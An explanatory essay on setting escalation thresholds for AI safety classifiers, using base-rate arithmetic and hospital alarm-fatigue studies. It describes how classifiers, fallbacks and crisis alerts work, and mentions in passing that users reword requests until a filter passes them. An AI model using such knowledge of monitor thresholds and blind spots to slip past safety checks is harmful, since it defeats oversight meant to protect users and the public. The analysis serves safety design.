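# Setting escalation thresholds for AI safety classifiers when false alarms erode trust

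## What a safety threshold decides and what alarm fatigue is

A safety classifier is a system that scores a request, a reply or a whole conversation for one kind of danger, such as help with a biological weapon or a risk of suicide. Companies that offer AI chatbots run these classifiers alongside the chatbot. A threshold is the lowest score that triggers a response. The response may be mild, such as showing a helpline number, or severe, such as a call to the police, and any step up in response is an escalation.

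A low threshold misses fewer real dangers but raises more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. A low threshold would often be the easy choice if false alarms caused only a moment's annoyance, but they also affect how people respond to later alarms. A nurse, moderator or ordinary user who has seen fifty false alarms may take the next one less seriously, even if it is real. Hospital staff, who work among monitors that sound all day, call this alarm fatigue.

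### From text to score to action

Most safety classifiers for chatbots are AI models themselves, usually smaller than the model they guard. Developers train them on examples labeled dangerous or harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes revising one of its classifiers in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote its rules for what to block and allow, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful requests.

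A safety classifier produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free classifier that developers can build into their products. The classifier takes a text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, plus a yes or a no, for each of thirteen categories of content, including harassment, violence and intent to self-harm. A still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and gets a yes, but scores 0.38 for graphic violence and gets a no. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so they may choose different thresholds. It also warns that it will keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies built on the scores may then need recalibration. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore specific to one version of one classifier. A score of 0.8 also doesn't guarantee that 80% of such texts are dangerous.

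Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter to show how a threshold turns a score into an action. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, and it tends to remove true alarms along with false ones. Google adds that 0.5 is a poor choice when one kind of error does more harm than the other, or when what the classifier is looking for is rare. Both conditions are common in safety work.

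Building a better classifier helps, but dangerous and harmless requests often look alike. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly available classifier, notes that the vocabulary of weapons, malware and self-harm also appears in journalism, legal analysis, defensive security and victim support. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they hope to prevent. As long as the classifier's scores for dangerous and harmless requests overlap, any threshold in the overlap will misclassify some of them.

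### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

A hypothetical chatbot service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 involve a real crisis. Its classifier flags 95% of the crises and 2% of everything else. These figures are invented, but most people would consider such rates good. The conversations divide as follows.

| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 (true positives) | 19,980 (false positives) | 20,930 |
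| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 979,020 (true negatives) | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four quantities come from this table, and each divides by a different total:

- Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags: 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 19,980 of 999,000, or 2%.
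- Precision is the share of flags that are real cases: 950 of 20,930, or about 4.5%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, before anyone applies a classifier: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

Each true alarm arrives with about 21 false ones. This surprises people because they confuse the share of harmless conversations that get flagged with the share of flags that are false. The classifier flags only 2% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of these conversations that they make up nearly all of its flags. Tuzhykov (2026) notes in *SITO* that a false positive rate that looks small on a test set with equal shares of harmful and harmless messages can leave moderators with mostly wrong flags in practice. Computer security has long known this problem as the base-rate fallacy, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert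 Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main drivers of fatigue in that field.

Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Raising recall to 100% while leaving the other terms unchanged increases precision only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Raising only the base rate to 50%, as on a balanced test set, increases the same classifier's precision to about 98%. If the base rate stays at 0.1%, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly one in a thousand harmless conversations before half of the flags are correct.

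Now suppose that the service raises its threshold, and that recall drops to 80% while the false positive rate drops to 0.2%. The classifier then raises 800 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, a precision of about 29%. This is a great improvement for whoever reads the flags, but the classifier now misses 200 crises instead of 50. The lower threshold caught those 150 extra crises, but it raised about 120 extra false alarms for each one, compared with its overall average of 21 per crisis caught. Whether catching them justifies the extra false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who suffers it.

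### Three actions, and who pays for their errors

When a classifier flags a request, the system may refuse it or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for biology questions put to Claude Fable 5. When the classifier flags one, Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities, answers instead. The alarm reaches the user who sent the request. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have fallbacks of their own, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that their users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

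Blocking a harmless request is an over-refusal, and the user gets a worse answer or none. The user may also be charged, since Anthropic bills for some of the requests it blocks. When the classifier misses a request for help with a weapon, the user gets that help and the harm falls on strangers, possibly a great many of them. Because of this difference, Anthropic keeps what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

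Crisis help inside the conversation is a gentler response, and the person who receives the alarm is also the one who may be in danger. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. If it finds any, the user sees a banner that points to helplines and trained professionals. A false alarm takes a moment of the user's time and may leave them feeling misread. A miss leaves someone in crisis without the banner, though they may still get help because Anthropic also trains the chatbot itself to steer people toward human support. Since a miss can do more harm than a false alarm, a low threshold looks attractive for a single banner, but the case for it is weaker by the time a user has seen twenty.

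Some systems alert a person outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one friend, relative or caregiver as a contact. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but includes none of the chat. According to OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no reviewer sees the conversation and no message goes out unless the user has received the notice. OpenAI also alerts the parents of teenagers with linked accounts to signs of acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, it notifies the police when a conversation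 indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Reviewers see an alarm of this kind before the contact does, and they apply their own judgement on top of the classifier's threshold. The contact may be asleep, at work, or badly frightened by the message. A false alarm takes up some of the reviewers' limited time and worries the contact, and the user loses some privacy and perhaps a friend. If the message goes to the police, officers may visit someone who meant no harm. If the system misses a real danger, the user or someone they have threatened may die. Human review reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them, and OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always match what the person is going through.

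### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Researchers have not settled on a single definition. *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* (Ruskin and Bliss, 2019) defines it only by behaviour, as health care providers taking longer to respond or responding less often after excessive alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader definition that includes sensory overload and emotional strain. The behavioural definition is more useful for setting a threshold, because a log can record whether and how quickly people responded but not how worn down they felt.

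Neither version is limited to a single cause, and there appear to be at least two, distrust and load. Ruskin and Bliss describe the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to doubt the next alarm from the same device or a similar one. Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues attribute the problem in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, to a tension between rules written to miss as little as possible and analysts' limited capacity. Higher precision may restore trust, but a reviewer with time for 200 cases a day will not get through 900, even if all 900 are real. Either way, clinicians end up ignoring critical alerts along with trivial ones, as PSNet's patient safety primer *Alert Fatigue* (2019) explains.

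An alarm can also waste people's time without being false. A false alarm goes off when no danger exists, but a correct alarm may still be nonactionable, meaning that nobody needs to do anything about it. Ruskin and Bliss mention the ventilator alarm that sounds while a doctor is putting in a patient's breathing tube. It correctly signals absent breathing, but the doctor already knows. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) summarises the international standard for medical alarms, under which an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline. The alarm's priority determines how long they have. Klopfenstein and colleagues complain that many research projects have sorted alarms only into true and false, without considering whether anyone needed to act.

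The same gap exists in chatbots. A user might write about suicidal thoughts and mention that her therapist is on the phone. The crisis is real, but a helpline banner adds little. If 350 of the 950 true alarms in the worked example were like this, precision would still be 4.5%, but the rate people experience would be 2.9%, the share of flags that call for action.

Whether an alarm is false or merely nonactionable depends on what the developers built the classifier to find. Anthropic's crisis classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. Flagging a novelist's draft is correct if the classifier is meant to detect text about suicide, but it is a false alarm if the classifier is meant to detect people at risk. Tuzhykov settles a similar question in advance by asking whether a moderator should hear about the message. A victim's account of a scam counts as harmful if the scam is in progress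 and harmless if it is over, because only an ongoing scam calls for intervention. Under this kind of definition, many nonactionable alarms become false positives, which an evaluation can count.

Once people distrust an alarm, they may ignore it. A user may scroll past the warning banner, or a contact who has already received two false alarms may assume the third message is another.

People may game an alarm by keeping the system running but stopping it from going off. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a safety alert from the body that accredits American hospitals, warns of clinicians who set alarm limits outside the safe range for the patient. Security analysts write blanket rules that suppress whole classes of alert, according to Ndichu and colleagues. Chatbot users reword a request until it passes. Rewording doesn't necessarily show bad intent, and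 Anthropic itself tells users whose conversation has fallen back to another model that editing the message before retrying often helps.

Or people may abandon the alarm. Clinicians turn the device off, trusted contacts opt out, and chatbot users move to another service.

These failures look different in the records. An ignored alarm appears as a flag with no response after it. Gaming and abandonment leave fewer flags, which a careless reader could easily mistake for progress. If one in ten of the people in crisis in the worked example had already moved to another service, the classifier would still show a recall of 95% on the remaining conversations. It would reach 855 of the original 1,000 people instead of 950, but the table would not show the difference.

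## How hospital staff respond when most alarms need no action

Hospitals have used sensitive, error-prone alarms for decades, and researchers have counted the alarms and filmed nurses' responses. The counts leave little doubt that most alarms need no action. It is less clear whether useless alarms make nurses slower to answer the next one, and the two best-known filming studies disagree.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

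For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The study included all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. The hospital allowed sound only for alarms it considered clinically important and showed the rest as text on a screen. Even so, 381,560 alarms made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

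Four nurses with doctorates checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. Precision was therefore about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false. The nurses examined only moments when an alarm had gone off, so the study did not measure how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

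The share of alarms that were false varied widely by type. It was about a third for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms (45%), so the overall share of 88.8% is a poor guide to what a nurse would see with a typical patient.

That patient's heartbeat was faint in most of the monitor's seven leads (electrical views of the heart) but clear in one. The software missed the beats and raised alarms for a slowed or stopped heart. Drew and colleagues could see heartbeats in at least one lead in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart. Movement also caused false alarms, because brushing teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. Poor signal quality mattered less than the team had expected, since only about 9% of the false alarms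 came with a poor signal.

Other alarms came from default settings that staff had not adjusted. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135, and the hospital's default upper limit was 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising this patient's limit to 150 and switching the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message would have eliminated most of the audible alarms.

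The most frequent alarm, for extra heartbeats called premature ventricular contractions, was obsolete. The monitors flagged these beats 854,901 times, though silently at this hospital. Manufacturers created the alarm when doctors treated the beats with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the beats. The alarm was still in the monitors 25 years later. A safety classifier can likewise keep a category after the policy behind it has changed.

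Even true alarms seldom required treatment. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and an implanted device ended each episode without help from staff. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and Drew and colleagues considered it too extreme to make the monitor wait 30 seconds before sounding. A 10-second wait would have kept all 12 alarms and removed 85% of the 168. Short alarms are common elsewhere too. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reported 565,413 alarms in a newborn unit in Kenya, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

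Drew and colleagues thought it unsurprising that staff ignore alarms when only one in ten is real. They did not observe the staff, however.

### Whether exposure slows the response

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for empirical evidence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, which they said was scarce. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, for 210 hours in total. Half the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. The researchers first approached the nurses of patients with high alarm rates. They classed an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. By that measure, 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

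The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window, and sorted the alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. They also fitted a statistical model of waiting times to the 647 alarms in this analysis.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Raw median (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 75% (minutes) | Modelled response time (minutes) |
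|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled response time triples in intensive care and doubles on the ward between the lowest and highest exposure. In the raw ward data, the median rises from 9.8 to 11.6 minutes and then falls to 8.3 in the highest-exposure group, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. This looks more like nurses choosing between alarms than responding more slowly to all of them, although 58 alarms, probably from a handful of children, are too few to be sure.

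The sample was also too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' illness, and either could produce the same pattern without alarm fatigue. A child whose monitor sounds all afternoon may have a nurse who is busy with other children, or a loose sensor that the nurse already knows about. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that their finding is consistent with alarm fatigue. They cite one earlier study with a similar result, in which Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found slower responses for the quarter of adult orthopaedic surgery patients who had the most alarms.

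In 2017 the Philadelphia team published a larger study, based on 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, and only 50 of them, about one in 235, were actionable. This time the researchers could analyse many factors together. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), exposure to nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

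Several other factors were associated with response time. Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, and those with more than two took 10.6, which suggests that workload, which the first study did not include, matters a good deal. Nurses took 11.7 minutes when family members were in the room and 6.3 when the child was alone. If the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, they took 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. The widest gap was between alarms for lethal heart rhythms, which nurses answered in 1.2 minutes, and all other alarms, which they answered in 10.4.

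The 2017 result deserves more weight for wards because it comes from more video and a fuller analysis. But that study filmed no intensive care unit, so it does not overturn the earlier finding for intensive care, where raw response times rose steadily with exposure.

### Long-term fatigue or sensible triage

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that researchers suggested long-term fatigue may matter more than recent exposure to alarms. If so, a study of only the previous two hours would miss the effect of years of useless alarms. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, twice as long as newer colleagues, and response times grew by 15% with each hour of a shift. If that growth compounds, the delay roughly triples over eight hours. But experienced nurses may know better which alarms can wait, and people tire during a shift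 whether or not alarms are sounding.

Alternatively, the nurses may be practising triage, judging which alarms matter and finishing other work when one probably doesn't. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that they responded to the 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital takes this as a sign that they were very skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. "Their intuition was correct," Bonafide told HealthDay (2017), which also reported that the delays endangered none of the 100 children. This is only partly reassuring, because zero harmed patients in 100 is compatible with a true rate of harm as high as about 3%.

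Other observations of nurses fit triage too. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten premature infants in a Dutch intensive care unit for a total of 99 days. When a critical alarm went off with no nurse in the room, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. The typical alarm for low oxygen lasted ten seconds, so many had stopped before anyone could have walked there. Nurses were more likely to come when an alarm lasted longer, and they came faster for infants who were unstable. All critical alarms also went to the nurses' handheld devices, and in a survey most nurses said that they looked at the device and considered the infant's background before deciding whether to go.

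*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) recorded how nine nurses explained their decisions as they made them. For 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, they decided not to respond and made no further checks. Their most common reason was that they already knew something reassuring, such as that a medical team was with the child. The 67% figure is uncertain because, as MDedge points out, nurses heard only 45 of the study's 207 alarms from outside the room, so it represents about 30 decisions.

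Medical Xpress (2017) reports that a project cut alarms from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response times had not improved four months later. Fewer alarms should have sped nurses up if recent exposure was slowing them down, so recent exposure looks like a weak explanation there too. Long-term fatigue remains possible, since four months may be too short for trust to recover. The result also fits triage, if the remaining alarms were no more likely than before to need action.

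Research from the past two years has not resolved the dispute. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in fatigue scores between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is slight evidence that fatigue does not build up with exposure, but the sample was small and the nurses rated themselves. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that response times fell by 15 to 23% among nurses who were reminded of their training in alarm management, while nurses who worked without the reminder did not get faster. Habit and attention evidently also affect speed, so a slow response does not by itself show that there are too many alarms.

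Triage explains the evidence from hospital wards better than fatigue does. A fatigued nurse might be slow to answer every alarm, but these nurses were quick when it mattered. They knew the patient and could look through a window, and Marjorie Funk, a professor of nursing at Yale, told HealthDay that alarms for serious events sound different from the rest. A trusted contact who gets one of OpenAI's short messages has much less information. People who cannot tell one alarm from another have to treat them all alike, so false alarms probably harm their response more than a nurse's.

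### Telemetry wards and silenced alarms

Even skilled nurses cannot triage alarms they do not hear, a particular risk on telemetry wards, where patients wear wireless heart monitors. Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm-related deaths for the Boston Globe, explains that these monitors generally sound only at the nurses' station. One 15-bed unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore recorded an average of 942 alarms a day.

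The best-known death linked to alarm fatigue occurred in January 2010 at Massachusetts General Hospital, where an elderly man's heart rate fell over 20 minutes and then his heart stopped. Low-level alarms sounded at the nurses' station and messages scrolled across three hallway signs, but none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing or seeing them. The nurses told state investigators that constant alarms had desensitised them. Someone had also turned off the monitor's crisis alarm, and the investigators did not say why.

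Kowalczyk's investigation also describes a 2008 death at Tobey Hospital in Massachusetts that had a different cause. The battery in a man's telemetry monitor died, and the screen at the nurses' station showed a flat line for more than two hours. The system had no audible alarm for a dying battery, so reducing the number of alarms would not have saved him, though adding a battery alarm might have.

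Both hospitals later hired people whose only job is to watch the monitors. This and other monitoring improvements were expensive for the group that runs Tobey, which spent $1 million on the watchers alone in the first year. A watcher may also give nurses a false sense of security. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes a death in Pennsylvania in which a nurse had silenced the alarm in the room and was relying on a technician at the central monitors, who was also handling other duties.

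Staff often have ordinary reasons to silence an alarm, such as having just checked the patient or wanting to let the patient sleep. Sometimes they assume the alarm is false. A nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (2025), an interview study, said she would silence an alarm without checking if it kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days. Another nurse described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because the alarm for it was off. According to Kowalczyk, hospital engineers told the Joint Commission that staff had disconnected or taped over monitor speakers.

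It is hard to say how common the dangerous kind of silencing is. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 57.65% of responses to alarms in one set of intensive care observations as ineffective. But this category includes delaying, ignoring, silencing or deactivating an alarm without investigation, so it mixes neglect with what other researchers would call triage. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that almost all of 24 surveyed nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead caregivers to disable them. This is good evidence of what nurses believe, but the survey did not count disabled alarms.

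Turning an alarm off is worse in one respect than responding to it slowly, because the nurse no longer hears the true alarms either.

### What the death counts can and cannot show

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. In 36 of the 98, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off. The Commission also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems between January 2005 and June 2010. Both counts are probably too low, since hospitals do not report every case. The Commission warns that the reports it receives are mostly voluntary and can't be used to determine how often such events happen.

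A larger problem is that "alarm-related" covers much more than alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission gives counts for absent alarms, improper settings and alarms that staff could not hear, but no number for fatigue, which it calls the most common contributing factor.

Lacker identified 35 deaths related to alarm management in Pennsylvania's records from June 2004 to December 2010, 28 of which involved telemetry monitors. In 14 of the 35 cases, staff had not connected the patient to the equipment or had not noticed that it was disconnected. Six patients died after going unmonitored around diagnostic tests such as scans, and four deaths involved equipment failures. In six cases, staff responded inadequately to an alarm, and in four of those the nurse was busy with another patient. In four other cases, staff had silenced the alarm. Alarm fatigue could have played a direct part in at most about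 ten of the 35 deaths, unless it also explains why some patients were off their monitors.

How the deaths are classified depends on who reviews them. Kowalczyk cites a separate analysis of Pennsylvania's reports, also with 35 deaths, that attributes nine partly to alarm fatigue. Lacker told her that many of the patients were elderly and extremely ill, and that it was unclear whether a faster response would have saved them.

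Working with the research institute ECRI, Kowalczyk counted 216 deaths nationally in the same FDA database and over the same period as the Joint Commission's 566. Her count covers only vital-sign monitors, which probably explains much of the difference. In 25 of the 216 cases, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. In 40, the alarm never sounded, usually because staff had not turned on the monitor or had programmed it wrongly. In nearly 100, the manufacturer could not determine what had gone wrong or was still investigating.

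The people who supply these reports also have reputations to protect. Hospitals almost always blame the monitor at first, but its manufacturer almost always concludes that it worked. In 49 cases where a hospital reported no warning, the monitor's internal record showed that it had worked, often at a volume too low to hear. Roger Mark, who heads a laboratory at MIT, told Kowalczyk that missing a real event is far worse for a manufacturer than a false alarm, because a nurse who fails to respond to an alarm takes the blame. This gives manufacturers a reason to make alarms too sensitive, even when that makes patients less safe.

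The deaths show that missed and silenced alarms can kill, but not how much a given number of false alarms raises the risk. Nobody recorded how many alarms the same staff had heard or how many patients a sensitive setting had saved, and anyone setting a threshold needs both figures.

### Overrides of medication alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians when a drug may interact with another or when the patient may be allergic to it. Clinicians can override these warnings, and the software logs their choices, so override rates are easy to collect. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites override rates of 49 to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become a habit that carries over to true alerts.

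A high override rate does not prove that staff dismiss alerts out of habit. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that doctors overrode an alert about blood pressure treatment in patients with kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243, or 59.6%. But in 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they did, the alert prompted some action in most of the cases counted as overrides.

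Evidence that overrides rise with exposure to alerts is also hard to interpret. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. According to the review, the study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients.

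*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts about common painkillers that might not suit a patient's genes. Clinicians became more likely to override with each additional alert, as the fatigue theory predicts. But the alerts also appeared when patients renewed prescriptions, and many patients had already taken the drug without trouble, so by the third or fourth alert the doctor may have had good evidence that it was wrong.

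## How people adjust to an unreliable alarm

On a hospital ward, researchers cannot easily separate alarm fatigue from triage or a heavy workload. In a laboratory, they control how often the alarm is right and what else participants have to do, so they can tell whether the alarm itself changed how people respond. But most participants are students, the sessions are short and nobody's life depends on the outcome.

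### Responding in proportion to precision

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the precision of a warning and timed the responses. Participants also had a tracking task, and bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses to warnings. They responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision the response times were bimodal, with a fast cluster and a slow cluster. The average of such data can be misleading because few responses may fall near it.

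Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were essentially optimal for the payoffs. If only one warning in twenty is correct and dropping another task costs money, finishing that task first is a sensible choice. On this account, telling people to be more vigilant will do little unless the alarm becomes more precise or people lose less by responding. Getty and colleagues called the experiment preliminary, but it fits the triage explanation of nurses' delays.

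*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a second experiment from the same year, in which cockpit alarms interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so those who expected a quarter to be true answered about a quarter. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

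Psychologists call the first pattern probability matching. It occurs in many kinds of repeated choice. Ellerby and Tunney note in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that people match probabilities even when doing so lowers their total reward. With alarms, the loss can be large. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, a needless response loses 1 point, and ignoring a true alarm loses 10. Someone who answers every alarm loses 75 points. Someone who answers a random quarter of them makes about 19 needless responses and ignores about 19 true alarms, losing about 206 points.

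In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants only partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, and they were still responding to worthless ones at the end of the experiment. A worthless warning was hardest to ignore when the display combined it with the information they were judging.

In all three experiments, people responded less, or less quickly, to a less precise alarm, but the results suggest different curves for how response falls with precision. People who correctly weigh missed events against wasted responses should keep responding until precision drops below some point and then largely stop. With probability matching, the response rate falls by one point for each point of precision lost. Meyer's participants would keep responding below the point where they should stop. Matching has the most direct support as a description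 of how often people respond, but Bliss and colleagues tested no alarm with a precision below 25%. If matching held at the 4.5% precision of the chatbot service in the worked example, people would answer about one alarm in 22. The hospital evidence gives a reason to doubt this, since nurses in Philadelphia quickly answered the one alarm in 235 that mattered. They could find out which alarm that was instead of responding at random.

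### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system affects people even when it is silent. Meyer's results suggested two kinds of trust, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (relaxing when it doesn't). In principle, false alarms should weaken only compliance, since they make an alarm less informative, and misses should weaken only reliance, since they make silence less reassuring.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. In the experiment, 32 students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. One group worked without help. The other groups each had an automated aid that spoke a warning,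 and the researchers told them whether the aid was reliable and, if not, which kind of error it would make.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time when the alarm was true (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 (same failures, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 |

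Misses did not reduce compliance. The miss-prone aid caught only 8 of 40 failures, but when it raised an alarm, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms roughly quadrupled response time. Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower, and worse at telling failures from normal readings, than students with no aid.

The slower students were checking the alarms. The aid's precision was 56%, so pure probability matching would have meant agreeing with 56% of both true and false alarms. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Across all 72 alarms, that makes a response rate of about 67%, which is not far from matching, but most of the responses were to true alarms. A response rate alone therefore reveals little about how many real dangers people catch, which depends a great deal on whether they can look at the gauge.

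False alarms also damaged reliance. The aid that was prone to them never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until there was an alarm. Yet on trials without an alarm, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms give the whole system a reputation for being wrong. They also acknowledge that this group may simply have had more interruptions.

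Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses is too broad for their evidence, which came from groups of eight students, each using an aid that made only one kind of error, with only a bonus at stake. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that miss-prone alerts were harmful, while a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. In other experiments, compliance and reliance ranged from nearly independent to each being affected by both kinds of error. The safest reading is that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, though each error can also affect the other behavior, and that which error is worse depends on the consequences of each.

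Reliance is easy to overlook with chatbots because nobody sees the classifier when it doesn't raise an alert. A parent who switches on distress alerts may start to take the absence of alerts as good news and ask fewer questions. In the worked example, about one in 19,600 unflagged conversations involved a crisis. Raising the threshold changed this to about one in 5,000. A family would not notice the difference, although the classifier now missed four times as many crises. Parents can't learn from experience how much the absence of alerts should reassure them, so the company would have to tell them.

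### Air traffic alerts and tornado warnings

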